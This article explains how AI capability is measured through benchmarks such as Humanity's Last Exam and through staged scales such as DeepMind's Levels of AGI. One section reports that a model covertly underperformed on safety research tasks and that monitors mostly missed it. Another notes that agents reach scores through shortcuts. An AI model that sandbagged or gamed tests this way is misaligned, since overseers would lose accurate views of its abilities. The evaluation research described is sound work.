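# Staged levels and task-specific benchmarks as measures of AI capability

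## What it means to measure an AI system's capability

The capability of an AI system is what the system can do under suitable conditions, such as translating a contract or repairing a computer program. Developers, buyers and regulators cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it from the system's behaviour and report the result in several forms. A staged level places the system on an ordered scale of general ability, with steps defined in words or by comparison with people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it yields a number for comparing systems. An ability profile falls between the two, rating each ability separately without giving a total. A composite index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

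### Capability and performance

A test result records performance, meaning what the system did on these tasks, with this wording, on this occasion. Psychologists have long distinguished performance from underlying competence, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. Infants watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which Firestone takes as evidence that they know unsupported objects fall. They also drop their favourite toys without apparent concern, so an observer who saw only this might conclude that they lack that knowledge. On Firestone's reading, they have it, but poor motor control keeps it from showing in their everyday behaviour.

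Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". (The quotation marks are theirs, and the proposal does not depend on models being agents.) Their running example is a man who is supposed to be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single verdict is weak evidence either way, since he may guess correctly or make a mistake because the room is badly lit. Even a perfect record is not evidence of the skill if he has seen the vases before and memorised their labels. Language models can also be right by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the correct answer without doing any addition.

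*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing weaknesses in models, warns against reading one failed test item as a missing capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, random variation in the model's output or a fault in the software that reads the answer. It therefore defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items. How stable the pattern must be depends on what is at stake. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern.

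### The vocabulary of testing

Every benchmark uses something countable to measure something abstract. For GSM8K, a typical benchmark made up of grade-school mathematics word problems, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the phenomenon of interest (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (short written answers to the problems) and the metric (whether the answer exactly matches the correct one).

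Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a serious failure of construct validity, in which a system that had learned to classify malignant skin cancers from photographs was using the presence of a ruler as an important cue. Other failures can be much harder to notice. Problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests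 to compare results.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. A random sample of adults would presumably do far worse, and a system that scored between the two groups would be above or below "human level" depending on which group the researchers had recruited. Researchers often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or online workers. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers who test for chemical and biological danger should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited.

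A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This happened with HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021 on which the leading models now get nearly identical scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each of 60 benchmarks with the statistical noise in the scores, and rated 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated. Their index measures how close together the top scores are, which can happen at low scores too, so a high rating does not always mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation also differs from reaching human level, because systems can pass the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. A saturated benchmark may still be useful, since *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that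 transcripts of models working on such tests carry information about capability even after the scores have converged.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated" and compares the problem to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Models can also find answers during a test. When researchers at Shandong University gave models web access for these tasks, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs.

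A model's score can depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test, such as its tools, memory and prompts. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one harness and 55.4% in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, conclude from such gaps that a score on long tasks measures the model and the harness together. The usual size of the effect is uncertain because most published comparisons rely on single runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did simply rerunning the test. The harness OpenCode was an exception with two models, trailing both other harnesses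 by 8 to 9 points with one and beating one of them by 14 points with the other. To judge what the model itself can do, a reader therefore needs to know which harness was used and roughly how much the score varies by chance.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show that the second-place runner beat the third-place runner, but not by how much. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The distinction comes from a classification of scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946. It matters here because subtraction and averaging make sense only where the steps are equal.

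A percentage score is an interval scale for the number of tasks solved, since 20 points on a test of 100 tasks is always 20 tasks, but it is usually not an interval scale for ability. Imagine a test of 100 programming tasks, of which 60 would take a skilled programmer a quarter of an hour each, 20 a full day each and 20 a month each. If a system solves the shorter tasks first, moving from 40% to 60% means finishing the quarter-hour tasks, and moving from 60% to 80% means solving the day-long ones. Most people would call the second gain far larger, though both are 20 points. With a different mix of tasks, the first gain could be the larger one.

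Equal gains in percentage score represent unequal gains in ability, even if every task is equally hard. Specialists in mental testing often assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and therefore measure ability by the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of about 0.81 units, while a rise from 60% to 80% is a gain of about 0.98. The conversion is accurate only to the extent that the logistic curve fits.

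Staged levels are more obviously ordinal. Level 3 is above level 2, but the usual verbal definitions don't make the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 3 to 4. Some researchers try to make the steps equal by tying levels to a quantity. Romero and colleagues take the share p of the world's population that would succeed at a task and set the level at −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Each step up then means that a tenth as many people would succeed. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on such tasks, however, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from the groups for which they have data.

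### Three questions people ask of a measure

People who ask how capable an AI system is may want to know whether it can do a particular job, how close it is to general human ability, or whether it has acquired a dangerous skill. A measure that helps answer one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

An employer who wants a system to reconcile invoices would get the most direct evidence from a benchmark made of invoices like the employer's own. Few benchmarks are that close to real work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. An ability profile provides less direct evidence, since the employer has to compare what the job demands with what the system is good at. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes this comparison across eight dimensions of capability. Its method also requires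 an assumption about whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, or whether the weakest ability decides the outcome. A staged level helps this employer least, because the employer can't tell from "Competent across most cognitive tasks" whether reconciling invoices is one of those tasks.

People invented staged levels to assess whether AI has reached general human ability. This is usually a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though the exact definition is disputed. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' definitions. Google's resembles the one just given, while OpenAI's refers to "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might meet one definition and fail the other, and neither specifies whether the comparison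 is with an average person or the best one. Google DeepMind's levels try to measure general ability directly by grading systems on both performance and generality. A single benchmark provides very little evidence of general ability, since machines have beaten people at narrow tasks for decades. A profile of a system's abilities shows where it falls short of people, but somebody still has to decide which shortfalls matter.

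For dangerous skills, the question is closer to yes or no, such as whether a system can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power grid. A general level is a poor guide because a system could have the dangerous skill and be mediocre at other tasks. A profile may show that a system is strong in chemistry and planning without showing that it can combine them. Developers therefore use specific tests, and flaws in those tests become safety problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of one of the company's risk levels. Within two years, the company had declared that benchmark contaminated and was recommending SWE-bench Pro. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, since a better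 prompt or harness might bring out a skill that the test missed.

### Testing tasks and testing abilities

Behind these choices lies a distinction that Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, drew before the arrival of today's language models. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does what its makers built it to do. The evaluator takes a set of problems M, measures the expected result R of the system π on each problem μ, and averages the results with weights p:

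Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

For a chess program or a postal sorting machine, the application largely determines which problems belong in M and how much each should count. Ability-oriented evaluation instead tries to measure a property of the system that lets it perform well over a range of tasks, including tasks that are new to it. Such an ability is often necessary but not sufficient for a task, as spatial ability is for driving. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, tasks are measuring instruments, while abilities are constructs that researchers must first define and then find ways to detect.

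The recommendation was to evaluate specialised systems by task and general systems by ability. For decades, the advice on general systems hardly mattered because there were few of them. Large language models have made them common. The same model now writes software, drafts letters and answers medical questions. Nobody can list in advance all the problems users will give it, let alone weight them, so an average score over any fixed set of problems reflects the evaluator's guess about what people will use it for.

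The division is less clear in practice. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out in *Just aware enough* that many specialised machines, such as delivery robots, need general abilities to do even their one job, because they work among people and other machines in changing surroundings. Ability testing also requires choosing which abilities to test, which is difficult. Psychologists have a long list of human abilities, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cautions that constructs validated for humans may not apply to AI systems, and that those validated for one class of AI system may not apply to another.

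There is also a dispute about how to report capability to the public. One argument for staged levels is that they are easy to communicate. A minister or a journalist can understand "level 2 of 5" without knowing what any benchmark contains, and the levels describe what would count as further progress before anyone has built a system that achieves it. Fletcher and Khan credit the DeepMind levels with treating AGI as a path rather than a single threshold, but object that the scheme does not specify which tasks should count. Two careful people could therefore place the same system at different levels, with no agreed procedure for resolving the disagreement.

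Those who prefer benchmarks argue that anyone with the tasks, the scoring rule and the harness can repeat the test and catch an error, and that a claim about 500 software repairs is specific enough to be proved wrong. Critics reply that benchmarks gain this precision by narrowing the question to what Fletcher and Khan call "closed worlds", where the problem is well specified and the answer is known. Benchmark makers do not always keep to such problems. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 18.5% set out to measure reasoning, which is an ability rather than a task.

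## How a task-specific benchmark produces a score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions in more than a hundred subjects, from category theory to ancient inscriptions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released it in January 2025, when leading models were already scoring above 90% on older question sets. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set, by OpenAI's o1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. Models improved greatly between those dates, but the scores also depend on which questions the organisers picked, how they graded the answers and what help each model had. Such choices can shift a score by anywhere from one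 percentage point to several dozen.

### Choosing the questions

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and others with graduate degrees, contributed questions. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the selection in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the exam's paper. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model on a panel that included GPT-4o and o1 got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening. Expert reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to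 the final set.

The filter lowered the first scores. If the organisers had kept the questions that models could already answer, o1 would have scored more than 8% without being any more capable, so the figure does not estimate how much expert knowledge o1 had. The consortium attributes the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and cautions against reading much into small changes near zero. DeepSeek R1 was not on the panel used for the filter but still scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, so the exam seems to have been hard for that whole generation of models.

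The score also depends on the share of questions from each subject. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. A model that answers 90% of the mathematics questions and 50% of all the others correctly would score about 66%. If HLE's eight subject groups counted equally, it would score 55%. Neither weighting is wrong, but someone who wants to know how well the model does in chemistry learns little from either total.

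### Writing the scoring rule and the answer key

HLE gives no partial credit. A language model, o3-mini, compares each final answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. A confident wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, describes different scoring rules for the tests the company runs. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of real programming jobs, gives zero to a code change that fails any essential check. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, gives separate scores for accuracy and for avoiding made-up answers.

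Any such rule needs a correct answer key, which is hard to check for questions this specialised. The consortium recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of the questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of the public set. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

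*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may come from the method, because the reviewers used models' own solutions as part of the evidence that a question was sound.

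Errors in the key put a ceiling on the score. If a share e of the answers in the key is wrong, and a system gets a share a of the sound questions right without ever reproducing the mistaken answers, then

score = (1 − e) · a

With e at 15.4%, a perfect system would score 84.6%, and a system that scored 74.2% would have answered about 88% of the sound questions correctly. The true ceiling may be higher, because disagreement doesn't always mean an error. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious, because a system can easily match a wrong answer if it has seen that answer before.

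### Setting the harness and the effort

The evaluator also chooses the harness and decides how long the model may work. Working time alone can have a very large effect on the score. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% of the problems on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition without extended thinking. It solved 47% when allowed 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to work through each problem, 53% with 32,000 and 58% with 64,000. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, the same model solved 3% both without extended thinking and with 64,000 tokens, so extra working time seems to help only with problems the model is already close to solving.

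On HLE, the consortium found that accuracy rose with the length of models' output up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, and concluded that a larger token budget is not always better. This conclusion is uncertain because the analysis sorts answers by the length that models happened to use, and models may write the most on questions they cannot solve.

A model with web access can look up an obscure fact that another model would have to recall, so tools change what the exam measures. The organisers tried to limit this by finding questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, then deleting those whose answers were easy to find. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, good questions held in reserve replaced some of the deleted ones. But the organisers ran the search check with models from early 2025, and later models may find answers that those could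 not. Skill at using tools may therefore explain part of the gap between o1's 8% and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2%.

Harnesses also affect scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. They are especially hard to hold constant for agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one remedy, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks in a shared harness, accounts for differences in cost, and analyses the logs automatically. Analysing the logs matters because agents often reach high scores through shortcuts, which most evaluations neither detect nor penalise.

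### Running the test

Even with everything fixed, a score has a margin of error. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

For o1's 8.0% on 2,500 questions, this comes to 1.1 points, the margin the consortium gives. Tests made of long jobs have far fewer items. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 scientific research tasks, so a score near 50% from a single run would have a margin of almost 12 points. Artificial Analysis runs that test three times, which reduces the random variation within each task but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks. The formula also leaves out every error described above, such as a mistaken answer key, which stays the same from run to run.

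An average can hide how consistently a system succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models at Google on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a whole family. Some drop is expected, because a system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is more useful to somebody who plans to leave the system unsupervised.

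### Comparing the score with people

The HLE paper describes a "marked gap" between models and human experts, but its main results table lists only models. The experts in this comparison are the contributors, each of whom supplied the answer to their own question. A model that scored 100% would match nearly 1,000 specialists, each answering within their own specialty.

Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% on the whole exam is almost certainly far higher than any single human could score. A person who knew all of mathematics and nothing else would score 41%, and someone who knew only chemistry would score at most 7%. A good specialist might still beat the model in one subject, but the total score doesn't show whether any would. To find out, researchers would have to give specialists questions in their own fields, written by other people, with a stated time limit and the same tools as the model.

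### Reporting one percentage

The rise from 8% to 74.2% does not measure improvement in the model alone, because the later system also had tools and its developer had had almost two years in which to see the questions. There was still real improvement. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the consortium's own testing, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% without tools in October 2026 on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam.

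HLE-Diamond, from the same two organisations, has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with it in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. A replacement was desirable by then because, as scores approach the ceiling that a faulty answer key creates, the differences between the best models depend increasingly on how they respond to flawed questions. The consortium had foreseen this and had announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for when models reached what it called the "noise ceiling".

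Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt at each HLE-Diamond question, without tools, and uses a language model to check the answers. A score of 68% has a margin of error of about 3 points. It cannot be compared with Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the questions and conditions differ. As with the old set, the new set's questions can end up in training data, because Artificial Analysis does not count it among its private tests.

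### How benchmarks wear out

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its statistical model helps to explain what happens. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is the logistic curve, which is steepest at 50%. At 95%, the same small gain in capability raises the score by only about a fifth as much. (Epoch AI also uses this formula to join many benchmarks into one scale that can outlast any of them.)

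A benchmark is therefore informative only for models within a certain range of ability, and models pass through that range quickly. The GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, so high that the test could barely have distinguished it from a better model, and 1% on the mock AIME, so low that the test could barely have distinguished it from a worse one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on the mock AIME, which left little room for a better model to score higher, but only 27% on FrontierMath.

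The recent record fits Epoch AI's range. GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, came out in late 2023, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index in September as saturated. HLE was replaced in the same index 21 months after its release. Phan and colleagues, who created HLE, had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That was probably too fast for models without tools, since the best result in the *Nature* paper, accepted that November, was GPT-5's 25.3%. A year later, such scores were far out of date.

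Contamination can speed up saturation. Once a benchmark is public, people copy its questions into repositories, papers and discussions, and developers collect those pages for training. Developers may also write practice problems that resemble the test, which raises the score without any question leaking. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

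Benchmark developers respond by keeping questions secret. HLE's organisers held back a private set, because a model doing much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones would suggest that it had been trained on the public ones. They also report separately on models released after the exam, because the builders of those models had access to it. Tests with private questions or held-out answers carry 60% of the weight in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the first version in which they make up the majority.

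When a test is private, outsiders have to trust its owner that the answer key is right. Zhai and colleagues could examine and repair HLE because its questions and answers were public. The errors in HLE suggest that a careful owner can still get many answers wrong.

### When a score understates ability

Leaked questions and shortcuts make a system look more capable than it is. Errors in the answer key, a poor harness and a low token limit usually make it look less capable. Refusals also lower the score, because an automatic grader gives them the same zero as a failed attempt.

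In November 2026, OpenAI described a less visible cause in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. An evaluator who used only the safety framing would have recorded a score more than a third lower than the model could achieve. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

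OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but it did not find the exact cause. The result weakens the assumption that a model fails only at tasks it cannot do, but it covers one kind of work and is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra holds back on academic questions. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, while the comparison between two framings revealed it. Evaluators could run the same check on other benchmarks by keeping the task fixed and changing its stated purpose.

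### What benchmarks leave out

A perfect score on HLE would leave most questions about work unanswered. The consortium notes that high accuracy alone would not suggest that a system could do autonomous research, since the exam consists of closed questions with known answers.

Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, argue that benchmarks neglect organisational difficulty, which arises when someone first has to obtain the goal, the information or the authority to act from other people, or reconcile them. Technical difficulty is the difficulty of doing the task once these are given. In their example, a human resources employee has to determine the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. Working out a date may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and a benefits administrator's files. Some of it conflicts, some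 is confidential, and a deadline is approaching.

They describe organisational work in four layers:

- The structure of work is the set of conditions that a worker faces, such as who holds which information and who may decide.
- Coordination requirements are the demands that those conditions create.
- Governance mechanisms are the ways in which an organisation meets the demands.
- Performance outcomes are the results.

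The paper focuses on the structure of work, which it divides into six dimensions. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) were described as including any of the six. That figure may overstate coverage, because a benchmark counted on the basis of its description, even if it reported no separate result for the dimension. Benchmarks usually represented authority as a written policy, and almost none included work with colleagues.

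Two of the paper's four authors work at Mercor, a company that sells expert-made evaluations and so benefits from demand for new ones. The count is still useful evidence about what benchmarks contain. It shows that few prominent benchmarks would reveal a weakness in organisational work, but not that AI systems have that weakness. Barres and colleagues also accept that holding the setting constant can be essential for measuring technical skill.

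*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can verify a proof or run a program's tests in moments, but people may disagree for years about whether a company chose a good strategy. Developers can use quick automatic checks both to train models and to score them. If progress is fastest where checking is easiest, benchmarks built from checkable tasks will exaggerate progress on other tasks. A weakness of this argument is that the size of the chasm is hard to measure without an agreed way to score open-ended tasks.

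Anyone can check or extend a specific test, so its defenders can reply that a gap in coverage is a reason to write more tests, such as ones that include colleagues or conflicting documents. Part of that work is under way in AA-Briefcase, a private test from Artificial Analysis, which gives models projects that would last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. It grades the quality of the analysis and presentation as well as whether the task succeeded. It is closer to office work than HLE but less precise, because its 91 tasks come from only four scenarios and part of the score depends on comparing one model's work with another's.

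## How staged levels of general ability are defined

A staged scale starts from descriptions of general ability instead of the tasks that a benchmark starts from. Someone then has to decide which description fits a given system. The best-known example is the "Levels of AGI", which researchers at Google DeepMind published in November 2023 and revised in 2025. OpenAI drew up its own five levels in 2024. Both scales resemble the older levels of driving automation for cars.

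### The driving-automation levels

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the six levels of driving automation in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 1 a single automated function assists. At level 2 the car combines several functions, but the driver must remain engaged. At level 3 the car can drive itself in some conditions, with a driver on standby to take back control. At level 4 the car needs no intervention under specified conditions, and at level 5 it needs no driver under any conditions.

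The levels of driving automation classify how a person and a car divide the work of driving, not how well the car drives. A slow shuttle that follows one campus route without a driver is at level 4. A car that steers itself on almost any motorway while its driver supervises is at level 2, even though it may have the harder driving to do.

The scheme helped because people had used "self-driving" for everything from lane-keeping to a car without a steering wheel. With numbered levels, lawmakers could write one set of rules for cars whose drivers must watch the road and another for cars that have no driver. According to J3016, the numbers imply neither an order of deployment nor an order of merit. Waymo, for example, operates robotaxis at level 4 but never sold a level 3 car. Still, the sequence from 0 to 5 misled people into thinking that a manufacturer perfects level 3 before attempting level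 4, and that a higher number means a better car.

### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, name the driving levels as their model, because a standard set of levels had made it possible to discuss policy and progress clearly. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. From these they drew six principles that they think any definition should meet:

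- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. A system need not think like a person or be conscious.
- Measure both performance and generality. A model that attempts every kind of task but is often wrong does not qualify, which was the researchers' objection to calling the chatbots of 2023 AGI.
- Require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
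- Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if nobody has put it to work.
- Choose tasks with ecological validity, meaning tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
- Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The principle about potential distinguishes this approach from definitions based on economic effects. If AGI meant a system that had replaced a certain share of workers, a law against automated legal advice could keep a system from qualifying without changing what the system can do.

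A system may perform at a lower level in everyday use than it is capable of. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was at the Expert level because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They add that it may have been only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A tester who follows the principle about potential would record the higher level, but the researchers also recommend benchmarks that approximate deployed performance, which would give the lower one.

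### Performance and generality

The levels combine performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Performance is rated from level 0, for things that are not AI, such as calculators, to level 5. Generality is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
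|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based language program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
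| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

The 2025 revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 ratings. The empty cells therefore apply only to the public systems of 2023.

An Emerging system has to match an unskilled person, but every higher level compares the system with adults who have the skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in it. For brain surgery, it would presumably mean surgeons, so a system at the 50th percentile would be only Competent even though it knew far more about the subject than nearly everyone alive. At the top level, Superhuman performance can include things that no person can do, and the researchers suggest communicating with animals as an example.

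The scheme usefully accommodates rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, while OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work, is closer to "Exceptional AGI". On this view, two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about a system's abilities and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

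### Assigning a level

A general system earns a level by reaching the required performance on "most" cognitive tasks. Let p be the system's percentile on a task and t the threshold for level L. The share of tasks that count towards the level is then

S(L) = (number of tasks with p ≥ t) / (number of tasks)

and the system's level is the highest L for which S(L) reaches the required proportion. Suppose that a system takes ten tests and lands at these percentiles of skilled adults:

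99, 97, 95, 92, 80, 75, 60, 55, 30, 20

Eight of the ten results reach the 50th percentile, four reach the 90th and one reaches the 99th. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system is Competent, because eight tasks meet the Competent standard and only four meet the Expert one. If it means at least 90%, the system is only Emerging, because a Competent rating would require nine tasks to reach the 50th percentile.

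The list of tasks matters just as much. If the testers had left out the three weakest tasks, four of the remaining seven would be at the 90th percentile or above, and the system would be rated Expert under the more-than-half rule. Splitting one task could have the same effect. If the task at the 99th percentile is programming, and the testers count four programming languages as separate tasks with equal results, seven of the thirteen tasks meet the Expert standard.

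The rule has a technical advantage over an average because it needs only an ordinal scale, but it ignores most of the results. Under the more-than-half rule, the sixth-best score alone decides the level of a system with ten results. The system above could rise from the 20th to the 49th percentile on its worst task, perhaps the largest practical improvement available to it, without changing level.

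Morris and colleagues do not settle which tasks count towards a level or what proportion of them a system must perform at that level. They refer to "most" tasks in one place and "the majority" of a future benchmark in another. They expect the eventual figure to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people also do better at some tasks than others and still count as generally intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory, a system at the 20th percentile on that task would be rated Emerging however well it did on the others.

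The researchers propose no benchmark because they consider choosing the tasks very complex and think it should involve several organisations and disciplines. They do describe what a benchmark would need, including open-ended tasks, tests of social understanding, a procedure for adding new tasks over time, and a rule on whether the people in the comparison may use tools, possibly including AI. Without such a benchmark, they call their own placement of systems approximate. They also suggest that developers publish the mixture of levels a model reaches on different tasks. This would avoid much of the trouble in the example above, because readers could see all ten results. In 2026 the company returned to the choice of abilities with a cognitive framework that rates them separately.

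### Autonomy and risk

A system's ability does not fully determine how much people let it do alone, so Morris and colleagues add a separate scale for autonomy. This scale is closer to the levels of driving automation than their performance scale is, because it describes how a person and a machine share a task.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Risks that the researchers list |
|---|---|---|---|
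| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Existing risks only |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate as equals | Training with a chess program | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
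| 4. Expert | AI leads while the person guides or does smaller parts | Advancing science through protein folding | Widespread ennui, mass job losses, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | An autonomous personal assistant | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The researchers say greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. They expected AI to be likely to succeed as a collaborator once it reached Competent AGI, and in the Expert role once it reached Expert AGI. They expected full autonomy to require at least Exceptional AGI. They point out that a lower level may still be preferable. For example, when fully self-driving (level 5) cars are common, people may still want manual (level 0) cars for teaching learners,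 driving tests or pleasure.

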